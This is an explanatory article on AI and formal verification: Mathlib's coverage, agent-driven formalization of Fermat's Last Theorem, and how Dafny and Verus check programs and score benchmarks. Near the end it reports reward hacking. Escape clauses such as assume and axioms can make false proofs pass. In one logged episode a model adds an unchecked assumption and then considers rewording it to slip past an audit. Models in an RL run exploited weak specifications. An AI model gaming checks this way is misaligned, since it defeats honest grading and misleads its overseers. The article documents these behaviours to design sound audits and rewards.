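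*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system for research papers that reports each gap to the author and recommends a repair. The author decides on any repair that would weaken a main result. An exam grader could likewise list every step the model had to add or change, so a person can decide whether the original proof had a harmless omission or a real gap.

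## How much of mathematics can be graded formally

Counterexample searches, expert reviews and the other tests above all start from a formal statement, and most recent research theorems don't have one yet. A grader can use a proof assistant on a problem only if three conditions hold:

1. Someone can write the formal statement, because the library defines the concepts in it or the missing definitions are feasible to add.
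2. The library contains the theorems that a proof would cite, or the solver can prove those as well.
3. The checker can process the finished proof at an acceptable cost.

Fermat's Last Theorem met the first condition long before the second. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a Lean version needs nothing beyond arithmetic:

```lean
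theorem fermat (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (a b c : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on a large body of number theory, and nobody had formalized most of it in Lean before August 2026. Checking also takes a lot of computing time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, compiled the finished Lean proof on a machine with 96 processor cores. He reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

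Other theorems fail the first condition. A recent paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, states a result about cuspidal automorphic representations. To define these in Lean, someone first has to define unipotent elements of a group, then unipotent subgroups, reductive groups, automorphic forms and automorphic representations. Buzzard gave this example in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, a discussion that Commelin (2026) started on the Lean community's chat. He added that some definitions need theorems before they make sense.

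A missing definition prevents grading because the grader has no challenge file, while a missing background theorem only gives the solver more work. For example, David Holmes said in the same discussion that he found it very easy to define abelian schemes, a family of geometric objects with a built-in addition, but had not finished proving that the addition is commutative.

### What the libraries contain

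Each of the three main proof assistants has a large public library, but their sizes are hard to compare:

| Library | Proof assistant | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Lean | 308,129 declarations in 7,563 modules |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Isabelle | 1,024 entries, about 325,400 lemmas, about 5.4 million lines |
| Mathematical Components | Rocq | About 150,000 lines |

The Mathlib figures come from *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), and the Isabelle figures from the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics*. In *2 million*, van Doorn (2025) announced that Mathlib had passed 2 million lines on 28 October 2025. Buzzard replied that he had heard more than 300,000 of those lines were blank.

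The number of definitions and theorems depends heavily on what is counted. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, gives 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions, and notes that Lean generated many of the definitions automatically. The total of 346,000 is higher than the later count of 308,129 declarations, even though the library had grown in the meantime, so the two counts must have included different things.

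The Archive has more than twice as many lines as Mathlib did in 2025, but it doesn't contain twice as much mathematics. Much of it is computer science, and its most reused entries include a tool for finding positions in lists, a framework for collections and a copy of a feature from the programming language Haskell. The Archive also has strong mathematical parts. *ALEXANDRIA*, a project at Cambridge, lists nine chapters of analytic number theory and the first formal proof of Green's theorem, a result in calculus, among its highlights in Isabelle.

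Rocq's mathematics is spread over several libraries. One of them, Mathematical Components, is comparatively small, yet it supported the formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a deep result about finite groups. Rocq is also ahead of Lean by one crude measure, the number of files on GitHub that contain proofs. Pike (2026), in *Hidden Theorems*, found about 339,000 such files for Rocq, 251,000 for Lean, and 183,000 for Isabelle and its relatives. One file may hold a single lemma or hundreds, and many of the Rocq files are probably for verifying software, so these counts don't show which system covers the most mathematics.

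For a grader, the relevant library is the one the challenge file can import. A Lean proof can't cite an Isabelle theorem, so the solver has to prove it again in Lean.

Mathlib's coverage also varies widely between fields. In number theory, Loeffler and Stoll had added the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions by 2025, along with a proof that every arithmetic progression whose first term and step are coprime contains infinitely many primes. In February 2026, participants in Commelin's discussion listed what was still missing. Kim Morrison called it embarrassing that Mathlib had no usable material on knots, "a quite elementary subject". Graph theory lacked cuts, flows and edge colourings, which undergraduates learn, though some of these were awaiting review. Rothgang, who works in symplectic geometry, thought the field could need a few dozen definitions, perhaps hundreds, and that Riemannian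 geometry might be similar.

### What a "share of mathematics" counts

People sometimes summarize this coverage as one percentage. Published figures and remarks give very different answers:

| Share covered | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Theorems on a list from 1999 that someone has formalized in any system |
| About 20% | *Annals* papers since 2020 whose results someone has stated in Lean |
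| 99% | Definitions in Mathlib, if only 1,000 more are needed |
| 10% or less | Commelin's intuition about the same definitions |

The last two figures come from a dispute over one estimate. Buzzard's team had gone through about 250 recent *Annals* papers and listed the concepts that Mathlib lacked. He thought that about 100 missing concepts would cover most of the papers. Another leading journal might add 100 more, and if each of the 200 needed two further definitions, the total would be 600. He concluded that Mathlib needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover essentially all of modern mathematics.

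Commelin questioned the estimate because Mathlib's own counter already showed 124,201 definitions. That would make the job 99% complete, but he guessed it was 10% or less. Robin Carlier thought that one entry on Buzzard's list, the K-theory of stable infinity-categories, still needed at least 100 difficult definitions. After these objections, Buzzard limited his claim to fewer than 1,000 "key definitions", each of which might require others. In this form the claim is plausible for the *Annals*, but it no longer measures the amount of work.

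Joseph Myers later noted that the list contained no graph theory, because combinatorialists publish less in general journals. He estimated that modern mathematics would fill more than 100 graduate textbooks with more than 100 distinct definitions each, or over 10,000 definitions in total. His estimate is better for mathematics as a whole, but it is also a guess.

The 20% figure is more useful to a grader because it counts theorems that people have stated formally. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* announced 50 such statements in August 2026. Buzzard's team had to build many new definitions to write them, and got those definitions into Mathlib. The proofs are a separate task. Renaissance Philanthropy, which funds the project, promises hundreds of statements in its project description, *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*. The other 80% of papers may well be harder, since a team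 that wants 50 statements has no reason to start with the most difficult ones.

The list of 100 theorems covers older and easier mathematics. Freek Wiedijk, who has tracked it for about two decades in *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems elementary. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last one missing. People have complained that the list omits the classification of finite simple groups and the Poincaré conjecture, among others. The 100% figure counts a theorem if any system has formalized it, so a single library may not contain all of them.

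Still, the ranking of the systems on the list has changed quickly. In April 2020, according to Wheeler, HOL Light had proofs of 86 of the theorems, Isabelle 83, Coq 70 and Lean 29. Lean now has the highest total on Wiedijk's page. The page also credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the HOL Light proof that the usual axioms of set theory don't settle the continuum hypothesis.

A successor, the 1000+ theorems project, tracks theorems that have their own Wikipedia article (Bakke, 2025, *1000+ theorems*). This list is broader, but it favours named results with a popular following and depends on volunteers to record what they have formalized. An early version of the Lean community's *1000+ theorems* page gave a total of only 37, probably because people had made few entries.

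### How fast the limit moves

AI systems have mainly changed the second condition. A model can now write much of the missing background itself, sometimes in days.

The strong prime number theorem, which estimates the number of primes up to x with a small error, was an early example. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set the goal of formalizing it in January 2024, and volunteers began working towards it. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had finished the formalization in three weeks, with about 25,000 lines of Lean. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, in March 2026 Gauss also formalized the proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in 24 dimensions. In July, a team submitted 1.2 million lines of Lean that disprove Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. That proof is weaker evidence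 of what a model can do alone, because it is listed in the timeline as "human-in-the-loop".

The largest human project of this kind was Buzzard's. He has £1 million over five years to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude formalized an older version of the proof in 11 days.

Anthropic reports that its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the group behind it, describes a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The work went as follows:

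1. An agent posted a theorem that it wanted to use as a "card" in a shared graph of dependencies.
2. Other agents usually checked that the statement was true as written before anyone worked on it. This caught several false statements early.
3. An agent proved the statement, citing other cards whose proofs might still be missing.
4. Agents looked for existing cards by their descriptions in ordinary language, so that they could reuse results.

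Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent could use a theorem without recompiling its proof. About 2,100 theorems had proofs by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents estimated in their shared plan on the morning of the fifth day that the rest of one major step, Mazur's theorem, would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

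People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally told the agents what to do first, for example to get Mazur's theorem "done soon". They supplied no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. But the agents relied on earlier human work, adapting 106 files from previous projects, following Buzzard's plan for the opening reduction and building on Mathlib throughout. Their main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more. The smaller primes come from an earlier formalization by Best and colleagues, which handles every odd prime below 37.

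Anthropic reports that the effort took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. It gives no price, and Buzzard wonders in his post whether the company spent more than his £1 million grant. The comparison is inexact because his grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and a guide through the modern proof for human readers. A smaller experiment suggests that cost need not restrict this work to large companies. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days.

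Mint quotes the Lean and Mathlib organizations as saying that the code for the Riemann hypothesis proof "depends directly only on Mathlib". Everything the proof needed beyond Mathlib was therefore in Alpöge's 17 million lines.

### Why definitions are slower than theorems

These projects had an advantage that many research problems lack. The Fermat agents must have written many definitions of their own, but none of them appears in the final statement. A wrong definition could at worst have produced a useless lemma, because the kernel would still have rejected an invalid proof of the theorem. In a theorem about cuspidal automorphic representations, a wrong definition would change what the theorem means, so someone has to read the definition even if a model can write it quickly.

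That reading happens mostly in Mathlib's review process. Rothgang counts 53 reviewers, including 26 maintainers, who can accept contributions. When the discussion of the *Annals* list turned to K-theory, Joël Riou offered to define the higher K-groups of a ring within a few hours, but warned that getting the definition into Mathlib might take much longer. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, notes that AI-written contributions have lengthened the review queue. A proposal from within the community, called "merely true", would send such contributions to a separate library. A similar library, Tau Ceti, opened in July 2026. AI systems write its contents and review one another's work, while people decide what it should cover.

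Separate libraries help with background theorems, which the kernel can check. They help less with definitions, because an AI reviewer can overlook the same mistake as the AI author.

It is also unclear how much of the Fermat proof the next project can reuse. Buzzard told Anthropic that such machine-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". But Anthropic concedes that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, and that it proves the deep theorems only in the special cases used to prove Fermat's theorem. A solver who needs Ribet's theorem in general would have to extend the proof first.

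### When a proof is too expensive to check

Checking a valid proof of a correct statement can still take more computing resources than a grader has. Compiling the source runs every tactic again, while replaying the exported proof through a kernel skips the tactics and is usually much faster. Exports can still be large, and Mathlib's takes up 5.9 GB in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

Buzzard used a machine with 500 GB of memory for the Fermat proof and still found moving between files slow. The proof has just over five times as many lines as Mathlib but takes almost 20 times as long to compile, so each line takes nearly four times as long on average.

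The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests that this factor may be very large in its field, which would explain why so few of the field's theorems are in Lean. This is plausible, but the factor is hard to measure. Wiles's paper on Fermat's Last Theorem has 129 pages, and the formal proof has about 10.5 million lines without generated boilerplate, or 81,000 lines per page. However, the formal proof also covers much of the literature that Wiles cites, which Buzzard puts at thousands of pages. If the total is 3,000 pages, the ratio falls to 3,500 lines per page.

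Length also depends on who wrote the proof. The compact edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof has less than 1% of the original's lines, so most of the original's length came from how the model worked, not from the mathematics. A grader who sets a time limit will therefore reject some valid proofs only because they are badly written. This hardly matters for contest problems, since their proofs are short.

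### Which problems reach a benchmark

Benchmark developers choose problems that they can state, which favours fields with mature definitions. The American Institute of Mathematics' list of problems in analytic number theory makes the selection visible, because it also names the problems that have no Lean version. Of the first 58, 28 have a formal statement and 30 carry the label "not formalized". The list gives no reasons, but the problems suggest several:

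| Likely obstacle | Example from the list |
|---|---|
| Mathlib lacks the concepts | How many components does the supersingular locus have in the moduli space of genus-4 curves? |
| The result concerns an algorithm's running time | Find primitive roots modulo a prime in polynomial time |
| The task has no fixed goal | "Improve the bound" on how often a zero of the zeta function can repeat |
| None is obvious | Does a certain measure of size, divided by √d, tend to 1 for some polynomials of degree d with coefficients 1 and −1? |

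The last example uses the Mahler measure, which Mathlib already defines and another problem on the list uses. A problem may therefore be labeled "not formalized" only because nobody has taken the time to formalize it. Formal statements are also not always ready to use. One of the 28 is false as posted because it asks for a constant C greater than C.

The omissions are uneven across topics. Five of the first 58 problems are about elliptic curves, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, and none of the five has a Lean statement. A benchmark made from the 28 problems that do have one would test a model on primes, sums of powers and zeros of the zeta function, and a reader could easily mistake the result for a score in number theory as a whole.

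Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, has a similar bias. It can include many Erdős problems because these tend to concern whole numbers, graphs and points in the plane. It leaves out the extended Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib's default values made the obvious formal statement false.

Problems for Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, also called lean-eval, should be hard but usually not open, and preferably have a published solution in ordinary language. They should be statable mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus at most a page or so of additions. The organizer also drops most problems that Harmonic's Aristotle can solve in a single query. This keeps out easy problems, but it handicaps Aristotle by removing the points it would most easily have earned, while a rival can still earn points on problems that Aristotle missed. The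 leaderboard can therefore show which systems have solved a given hard problem, but it is less suitable for ranking Aristotle against the others.

### Mathematical ability and skill in Lean

A formal score combines at least two abilities. The model has to find a proof and then write it in Lean, which requires knowing the library's names and conventions. Suppose model A finds correct proofs for 80 of 100 problems and can write 60% of them in Lean, while model B finds 60 and can write 90% of them. Model B would score higher, 54 to 48, even though model A is better at finding proofs.

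Testing performance on the same problems with and without Lean can separate the two. Ren and colleagues' report on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 includes a small comparison of this kind, on 15 problems from the AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers. DeepSeek's general-purpose model answered 8 correctly by majority vote over repeated attempts, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found Lean proofs for 6. Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that the gap between informal and formal reasoning was narrowing.

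The comparison supports little more than that impression. The general model had to find the number but did not have to justify it, while the prover was given the number and had to prove it correct. With only 15 problems, a difference of two could easily be chance. The result is also from 2025, well before models could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Live lean triathlon* has a better design for this question. Its developers give AI agents three levels of help:

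- only the formal statement, so that the agent has to find the whole proof;
- a sketch made of intermediate lemmas that are already stated in Lean;
- a "blueprint" that explains the argument in ordinary language, which the agent has to turn into Lean.

If an agent fails when given only the statement but succeeds when given the blueprint, it was probably missing the mathematical idea. If it fails even with the blueprint, the difficulty more likely lies in Lean, the library or details that the blueprint skips.

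Judged this way, the Fermat project is at one end of the scale. The mathematics was known in advance, and Buzzard wrote that the formalization "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. The project tested whether agents could translate a long argument, fill its gaps and coordinate their work. The coordination depended partly on software, since the run succeeded only after the switch to Prove2Me. Lean-eval is near the same end because it gives preference to problems with published solutions. Formal Conjectures is close to the other end because its open problems have no known proofs to look up.

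The two abilities are not fully independent, however. Anthropic says that Claude seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs when it looks for new results, much as it would with numerical experiments. So a model that is good at Lean may find more proofs as well as formalize more of them. In August 2026, when Claude produced a new result on the zeta function, Anthropic had two mathematicians study the argument while Claude and another employee formalized it. Evaluators could do the same and report both a human grade and a Lean verdict for each problem. Doing this for every problem is expensive, but a sample would be enough to estimate how many correct proofs the model fails to formalize.

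### Work with no formal statement to grade

Some mathematical work, such as proposing a conjecture, has no statement fixed in advance, so condition 1 cannot hold. Lean can confirm that a conjecture is well formed, and a prover may refute it, but neither result shows whether the conjecture is worth studying. Buzzard suggested giving an AI system hundreds of simple properties of whole numbers and asking it for interesting conjectures about them. He said that people had tried this with other software for decades, and he doubted that language models were clearly better at it.

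Definitions raise a similar difficulty. Morrison explained that mathematicians can define a knot as a smooth closed curve in space or as a pattern on a grid, each with its own rule for when two knots count as the same. Lean accepts both definitions. Proving them equivalent would be a large project, and until someone finishes it, the choice of definition determines which theorems about knots are easy to prove. A grader can test a proposed definition with sanity lemmas, but cannot tell from them whether it is the most useful one.

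In applied work, a formal proof doesn't show that its formal objects match the world. Axiom Math's EconLib, a Lean library for economic theory that the Lean FRO lists for June 2026, can be used to prove that a conclusion follows from assumptions about buyers and sellers, but checking whether real buyers behave that way requires data. The Navier–Stokes theorem is likewise about a set of equations, and proving it doesn't show how well those equations describe water.

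Exposition has no formal target either. Lean-eval is not meant to measure whether code is readable or reusable, and it accepts any solution that passes Comparator. Buzzard's grant, however, requires a document that lets people explore the modern proof of Fermat's theorem. He expects to keep writing it because he doubts that Anthropic will.

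## How Dafny, Verus and proof assistants verify a program

Ordinary software rarely needs advanced mathematics, so gaps in libraries such as Mathlib matter less for programs than for research theorems. The hard part is explaining to a tool why each loop and function meets its specification.

### Specifying the sum of an array

A function's specification consists mainly of preconditions, which must hold when another part of the program calls the function, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. Dafny marks them with `requires` and `ensures`. This program adds up an array of integers:

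```dafny
ghost function Sum(a: array<int>, n: nat): int
  requires n <= a.Length
  reads a
{
  if n == 0 then 0 else Sum(a, n - 1) + a[n - 1]
}

method SumArray(a: array<int>) returns (total: int)
  ensures total == Sum(a, a.Length)
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant total == Sum(a, i)
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    total := total + a[i];
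    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

`Sum(a, n)` defines the sum of the first n elements. It is a ghost function, so it exists only for verification and the compiler leaves it out. Its precondition rules out sums that run past the end of the array, and `reads a` declares that the result depends on the array's contents. `SumArray` is the code that runs, and its postcondition requires it to return the sum of the whole array.

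The number of passes through the loop depends on the array, so the verifier can't follow each pass for every possible array. Instead, the author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and after each one. Here, the invariant is that `i` never exceeds the array's length and that `total` is the sum of the first `i` elements. For the array [3, 5, 2], `total` takes the values 0, 3, 8 and 10 as `i` goes from 0 to 3. The `decreases` line gives a termination measure, a quantity that shrinks with each pass and cannot shrink forever.

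### From the program to a verdict

Dafny translates the program into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. Boogie then generates verification conditions, logical formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. If n is the array's length, the main conditions for `SumArray` are:

1. **Start.** The invariant holds at first: 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, and 0 = Sum(a, 0).
2. **Array access.** If 0 ≤ i < n, then i is a valid position in the array.
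3. **One pass.** If 0 ≤ i < n and total = Sum(a, i), then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and total + a[i] = Sum(a, i + 1).
4. **Termination.** If i < n, then n − i is positive and n − (i + 1) is smaller.
5. **Exit.** If 0 ≤ i ≤ n, total = Sum(a, i) and the loop has stopped because i ≥ n, then total = Sum(a, n).

The SMT solver, normally Z3, receives the negation of each condition. For the last one, it looks for values that satisfy all of the following at once:

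0 ≤ i ≤ n, i ≥ n, total = Sum(a, i), total ≠ Sum(a, n)

The first two imply i = n, and then the other two contradict each other. No such values exist, so the condition holds. Once the solver has proved every condition, Dafny accepts the program for arrays of every length.

Suppose the author leaves out the invariant `total == Sum(a, i)`. The code is still correct, and the remaining invariant is still true, but when the loop exits, the verifier can derive only that i = n. The array [5] with i = 1 and total = 0 satisfies that condition and violates the postcondition. This state never occurs when the program runs, but the remaining invariant doesn't exclude it, so Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition. A program that returned the wrong total could produce the same message, so a failed verification does not show whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete.

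Finding an invariant strong enough that every step preserves it is often the hardest part of a proof. Verus's guide to using language models lists this among the tasks the models still tend to fail at.

Verifiers also limit what they use about a called function. Verus, for example, ignores the function's body and relies only on its preconditions and postconditions (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026, *VerusBelt*). This keeps each query to the solver small, but the caller cannot use a fact that the specification omits, even if it is obvious from the code.

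### Rust and ownership in Verus

Verus applies the same method to Rust, a language widely used for operating systems and other low-level software. Programmers write specifications and proofs in a syntax close to Rust's own, as `spec` and `proof` functions alongside the executable functions. Some proof bodies can be left empty, such as the one in *Tunable Automation* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) showing that an even number greater than 2 is not prime.

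Verus relies on Rust's ownership rules for part of the verification. At any moment, a program may have several references that read a piece of data or one reference that changes it, but not both. In an example from Hance and colleagues, a function receives a read-only reference `x` and a changeable reference `y`. After the function writes 20 to `y` and calls some other function, Verus can still prove that the value behind `x` has not changed. In Dafny, two variables may refer to the same array, so programmers have to state which data each method may change. For data structures that need shared data that can change, such as doubly linked lists, Verus offers special types with ghost permissions that control access.

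Integer arithmetic is harder to verify in Verus than in Dafny. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, whereas Rust's common `u64` type stops at 2⁶⁴ − 1. A Verus version of `SumArray` would need a precondition that the running total always fits in a `u64`, and a proof that no addition exceeds the limit. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) consider such overflow checks one reason models do worse in Verus than in Dafny.

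### Programs in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq

A proof assistant can treat a program as a mathematical function. The Lean function below adds up a list and keeps the running total in `acc`:

```lean
def sumFrom (acc : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => acc
  | x :: xs => sumFrom (acc + x) xs

theorem sumFrom_eq (acc : Int) (xs : List Int) :
    sumFrom acc xs = acc + xs.sum := by
  induction xs generalizing acc with
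  | nil => simp [sumFrom]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [sumFrom, ih, Int.add_assoc]
```

The theorem covers every starting total, although a user probably cares only about 0. The same induction would fail for a theorem about 0 alone, because the function continues from x after the first element x, and the induction hypothesis would cover only a start at 0. The more general theorem serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in Dafny, and a theorem that is too narrow causes the same problem as an invariant that is too weak.

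To verify code with loops and changing memory, an author can define in the proof assistant what each instruction does and then prove theorems about the program. Researchers verified the operating-system kernel seL4 this way in Isabelle. Lean's newer `mvcgen` tactic generates verification conditions much as Boogie does, but Lean's kernel checks the complete proof, including the steps that produced the conditions.

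The theorem may still be about a model of the software rather than the code that customers run. Amazon Web Services addresses this for Cedar, its language for access rules, by extensively testing a Lean specification of Cedar against the production version in Rust (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*).

### What each verdict relies on

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean, Isabelle or Rocq |
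|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the program | Translation to Boogie and its axioms | Translation to formulas; assumed specifications for standard Rust types | Definitions that describe the program |
| Proof | Boogie and the SMT solver | SMT solver, usually Z3 | Kernel |
| Running code | Dafny's compiler and the target language's | Removal of ghost code; Rust's compiler | Compiler, or the link between model and code |

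The largest difference is in the second row. Z3 is far larger than a kernel, and Hance and colleagues describe the solvers behind Verus as neither verified nor proof-producing. If the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, the verifier accepts a false condition.

Researchers have found soundness bugs in Z3 and other SMT solvers by running them on many generated formulas whose answers were known. Similar testing has found bugs in Dafny's verifier and compilers.

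Hance and colleagues proved in Rocq that the rules for Verus' special types are sound in a simplified version of Rust. Their proof doesn't cover the Verus program itself, its translation or its removal of ghost code. They give the example of a bug that removes an infinite loop as ghost code. Such a loop makes any claim placed after it provable, because no run gets that far. Without the loop, the running program would reach the claim, which might be false.

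Verification also depends on the verifier's settings. Dafny's reference manual describes an option that replaces the axioms used in the translation, and warns that one memory-related option becomes unsound if different files use different values. A grader should therefore use a fixed command line that submissions cannot change.

### Timeouts and unstable proofs

Z3 searches with heuristics, and some searches would never end, particularly for formulas with multiplication or statements about all numbers. Tools therefore set a limit and count an unfinished search as a failure. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, a similar verifier for Python.

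The solver's path can depend on details with no logical importance, such as the order of declarations. Dafny's manual warns that some proofs may become slower or fail after "logically irrelevant changes", so renaming a variable or adding an unrelated lemma can turn a pass into a failure. A new version of the tool can have the same effect, and Dafny has offered an option that imitates version 3.3 to help users who upgrade. Authors can make proofs more stable by having Dafny verify each assertion separately or by limiting the solver's use of multiplication and division, though the second option requires more manual work.

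Instability adds noise to a score. Suppose a model solves 124 tasks, but 10 of its proofs are so close to the limit that each passes only half the time. On average the score falls by 4 percentage points, and two runs on identical submissions will often differ by one or two points. A kernel that replays a finished proof term does not search for the proof again, so irrelevant edits rarely affect the result.

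A grader can reduce the problem by fixing the tool's version and limiting the solver's steps instead of its time, so that a slower computer gives the same result. It can also retry failed proofs with different random settings. Retries are safe if the solver is sound, because any pass is a proof, but every model should get the same number of retries. The grader must also prevent submissions from setting their own limits. According to Verus' guide, Claude Opus models tend to request very large limits and then wait many hours for the tool to finish.

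### Escape clauses and how to find them

Programmers often need to call code that nobody has verified, so both languages let them assume facts without proof. This body for `SumArray` always returns 0, yet Dafny accepts it:

```dafny
  total := 0;
  assume {:axiom} total == Sum(a, a.Length);
```

The main escape clauses are:

| Effect | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a statement | `assume` | `assume`, `admit` |
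| States a lemma without proof | `{:axiom}` | `axiom`, or `external_body` on a proof function |
| Trusts a function's specification without checking its body | `{:extern}` | `external_body`, `external_fn_specification` |
| Leaves code unverified | `{:verify false}`, or `{:only}` on other code | `external` |

The `external` attribute is less dangerous by itself, because verified code cannot call a function marked with it. As Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* explains, developers usually call such a function from an `external_body` function, which introduces the assumption.

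The `dafny audit` command lists the assumptions in a program. The older option `-noCheating:1` makes Dafny try to prove every `assume` statement. By default, Dafny verifies only the files named on the command line and skips those they include, so a grader should add `--verify-included-files`. Otherwise a submission could move a false lemma into an included file.

For Verus, the guide recommends comparing the model's file with the original and searching the added text for words such as `assume` and `external_body`. This is easy, but detecting changes to the specification or code requires a parser. The comparison matters because the original file may already contain such words. In Bursuc and colleagues' Verus tasks, the space for the answer initially holds `assume(false)`, which lets Verus prove anything, so a grader that only ran Verus would pass a task that the model had left unchanged.

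Ma and colleagues audit every submission with both checks. The first compares the parsed specification with the given one, so changes in layout pass but a weaker postcondition fails. The second removes comments and quoted text, then searches for new escape clauses. As the team acknowledges, it misses any that are not on its list of forbidden constructs.

In one of their logged episodes, a model tested that limit. It worked out that the task's specification was impossible to satisfy. It then added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that every condition held. The audit rejected the submission. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

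### Benchmarks with a given specification

In these benchmarks, the model receives the specification and supplies either a proof or both code and proof. *DafnyBench* (2024) is the best-known set that requires only a proof. It has 782 Dafny programs with working code, from which the developers removed the invariants and other hints that the verifier needs. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score rose from 68% with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. The programs and their solutions are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

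Verus has smaller sets for the same task, such as Verus-Bench with 150 programs. Bursuc and colleagues built a much larger collection for "vericoding", in which the model writes both the code and the proof. It has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks. They tested nine models, which usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages in between:

| Language | Tasks scored | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
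|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | About 2,300 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

These figures exclude 4,006 further Lean tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8%.

The ranking of languages reflects more than how hard it is to verify programs in them. Models had been trained on Lean mainly through mathematics, and many Verus tasks were automatic translations. Among the successful solutions the team inspected by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated specifications.

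Part of the ranking reverses in one group of tasks, on arithmetic with numbers stored as strings of binary digits. One example is to write a function that adds two strings and prove that the result has the right value. The models together solved 30 of the 62 tasks in Dafny, 8 in Lean and 3 in Verus. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that an SMT solver helps less when a proof needs induction and arithmetic lemmas.

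Tan reports better results in Lean from a system that divides each task into smaller goals and repairs failed proofs. It solved 69.2% of a pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, compared with 46.2% when the same model repaired its proofs directly. It also solved 7 tasks from a harder set of 42 that had remained unsolved.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier's reward

Tan also trained open models on Dafny tasks. In the first run, the share of accepted answers rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and gave the model several turns to respond to the verifier's messages. With this setup, training raised the model's pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

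A reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else has another drawback. If every attempt at a hard task fails, all attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Ma and colleagues, from Berkeley and AWS, therefore give credit for each condition that the verifier can prove. They group the conditions into five categories, such as postconditions and termination. For category c, let N be the number of conditions the task requires and e the number that fail. The category's score is r = max(0, N − e)/N, and the weighted average over all categories is:

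Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w

When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and preconditions have weight 0.5. If a task has four postconditions and two preconditions, and only one postcondition fails, the score is Ω = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.83. The team fixes N before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding an easy invariant such as `true`.

Because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, the audit's penalties outweigh this partial credit:

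| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

When the task is only to restore a missing proof, the team also tests for the intermediate facts in a reference proof. For `SumArray`, it could insert the assertion `total == Sum(a, i)` at the start of the loop body and check whether the model's invariants imply it. Inserting the fact as another invariant would not work, because the verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that each iteration preserves them, so it could rely on the inserted fact when proving that same fact.

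The team trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and tested it on DafnyBench tasks that it had kept out of training:

| Training | Proof only (129 tasks) | Code and proof (124 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for complete success only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward with audit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The graded reward beats the simple one by two tasks in the first column, which could easily be chance, and by 28 in the second. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the team tested the model repeatedly during training and reported its best result on these same tasks. But it did so for every method, and this is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 tasks.

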